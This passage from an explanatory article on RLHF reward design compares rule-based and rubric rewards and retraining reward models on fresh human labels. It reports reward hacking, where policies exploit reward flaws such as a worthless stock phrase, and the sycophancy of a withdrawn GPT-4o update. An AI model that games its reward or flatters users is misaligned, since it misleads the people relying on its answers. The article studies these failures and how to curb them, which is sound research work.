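minus the usual KL penalty. A response that satisfies 90% of the rules gains 1.5 points, and one that satisfies 60% loses 1.5.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of length-corrected comparisons, while the best version without rules won 16.8%. Most of the advantage seems to come from telling the Llama judge to pass a response only if it was concise as well as satisfying the rule. When Wang and Xiong removed the concision requirement, the win rate fell to between 14.5% and 16.5%, depending on how they scaled the reward, so a general preference for brevity may have helped more than the rules themselves.

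They also trained for two passes through the data to look for reward hacking. Ordinary GRPO began to decline on one test after step 52, while the policy trained with rules did not. But a GRPO run with settings chosen to limit length did not decline either. On a second test, the policy trained with rules stayed about 5 percentage points ahead, which is a small lead with only 128 prompts.

Rules taken from preference labels can also repeat the raters' mistakes. If raters often choose warm answers with bad storage advice, DeepSeek-R1 may well write a rule that rewards warmth. A rule-based reward also doesn't measure anything the rules leave out, so if no rule mentions storage, the friendly answer with the fridge tip can get full marks.

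The same weakness affects rubric rewards, which many developers now use in place of preference models. Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and they cite two 2026 papers on reward hacking under rubrics. One of these, by Yang and colleagues, proposes a remedy called rubric dropout. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' criteria for supportiveness, for example, were flawed because they penalised responses that challenged the user.

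Experts may not agree on how to apply a rubric either. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists who shared a rubric and had practised using it together still agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses.

### Asking people again

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels of the same kind during training. People compare the current policy's responses, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and training continues. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019.

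Fresh labels help because they include more examples of whatever the policy has started to do. When one answer in 1,000 contains the stock phrase, about two of every 1,000 pairs have it in only one answer. Once the phrase appears in 29% of answers, about 410 of every 1,000 pairs do. If the phrase is worthless, raters will choose the answer that contains it about half the time, while the old reward model predicts they will choose it 95% of the time. Even a few dozen of these pairs would be enough to reveal the error.

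Timing matters, though, because once almost every answer contains the phrase, raters have few answers without it for comparison. If the phrase spreads to 99% of answers, only about 20 pairs in 1,000 still differ in whether they contain it. Developers could restore the contrast by pairing new responses with responses from an earlier checkpoint.

Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining implies that four rounds, each stopped at its peak, would bring four times the improvement of one. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that later rounds help as much as the first. Still, new labels on the current policy's responses may well help more than the same number added to the old dataset, where doubling the labels might raise the best achievable gain by only about 3%.

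The main drawback is the time people spend rating. At the 419 seconds per pair that CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, 5,000 comparisons take about 580 hours, and developers must either pause training until the ratings are done or continue with an outdated reward model. *ODIN* also points out that the approach works only if the ratings are good enough and developers can control the raters' biases. If raters prefer the friendly answer with the fridge tip, every new round will confirm that preference. The ratings may also get worse as training goes on, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study.

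Companies with popular chatbots can collect new labels almost for free from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But OpenAI believed such clicks had probably added to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update it withdrew.
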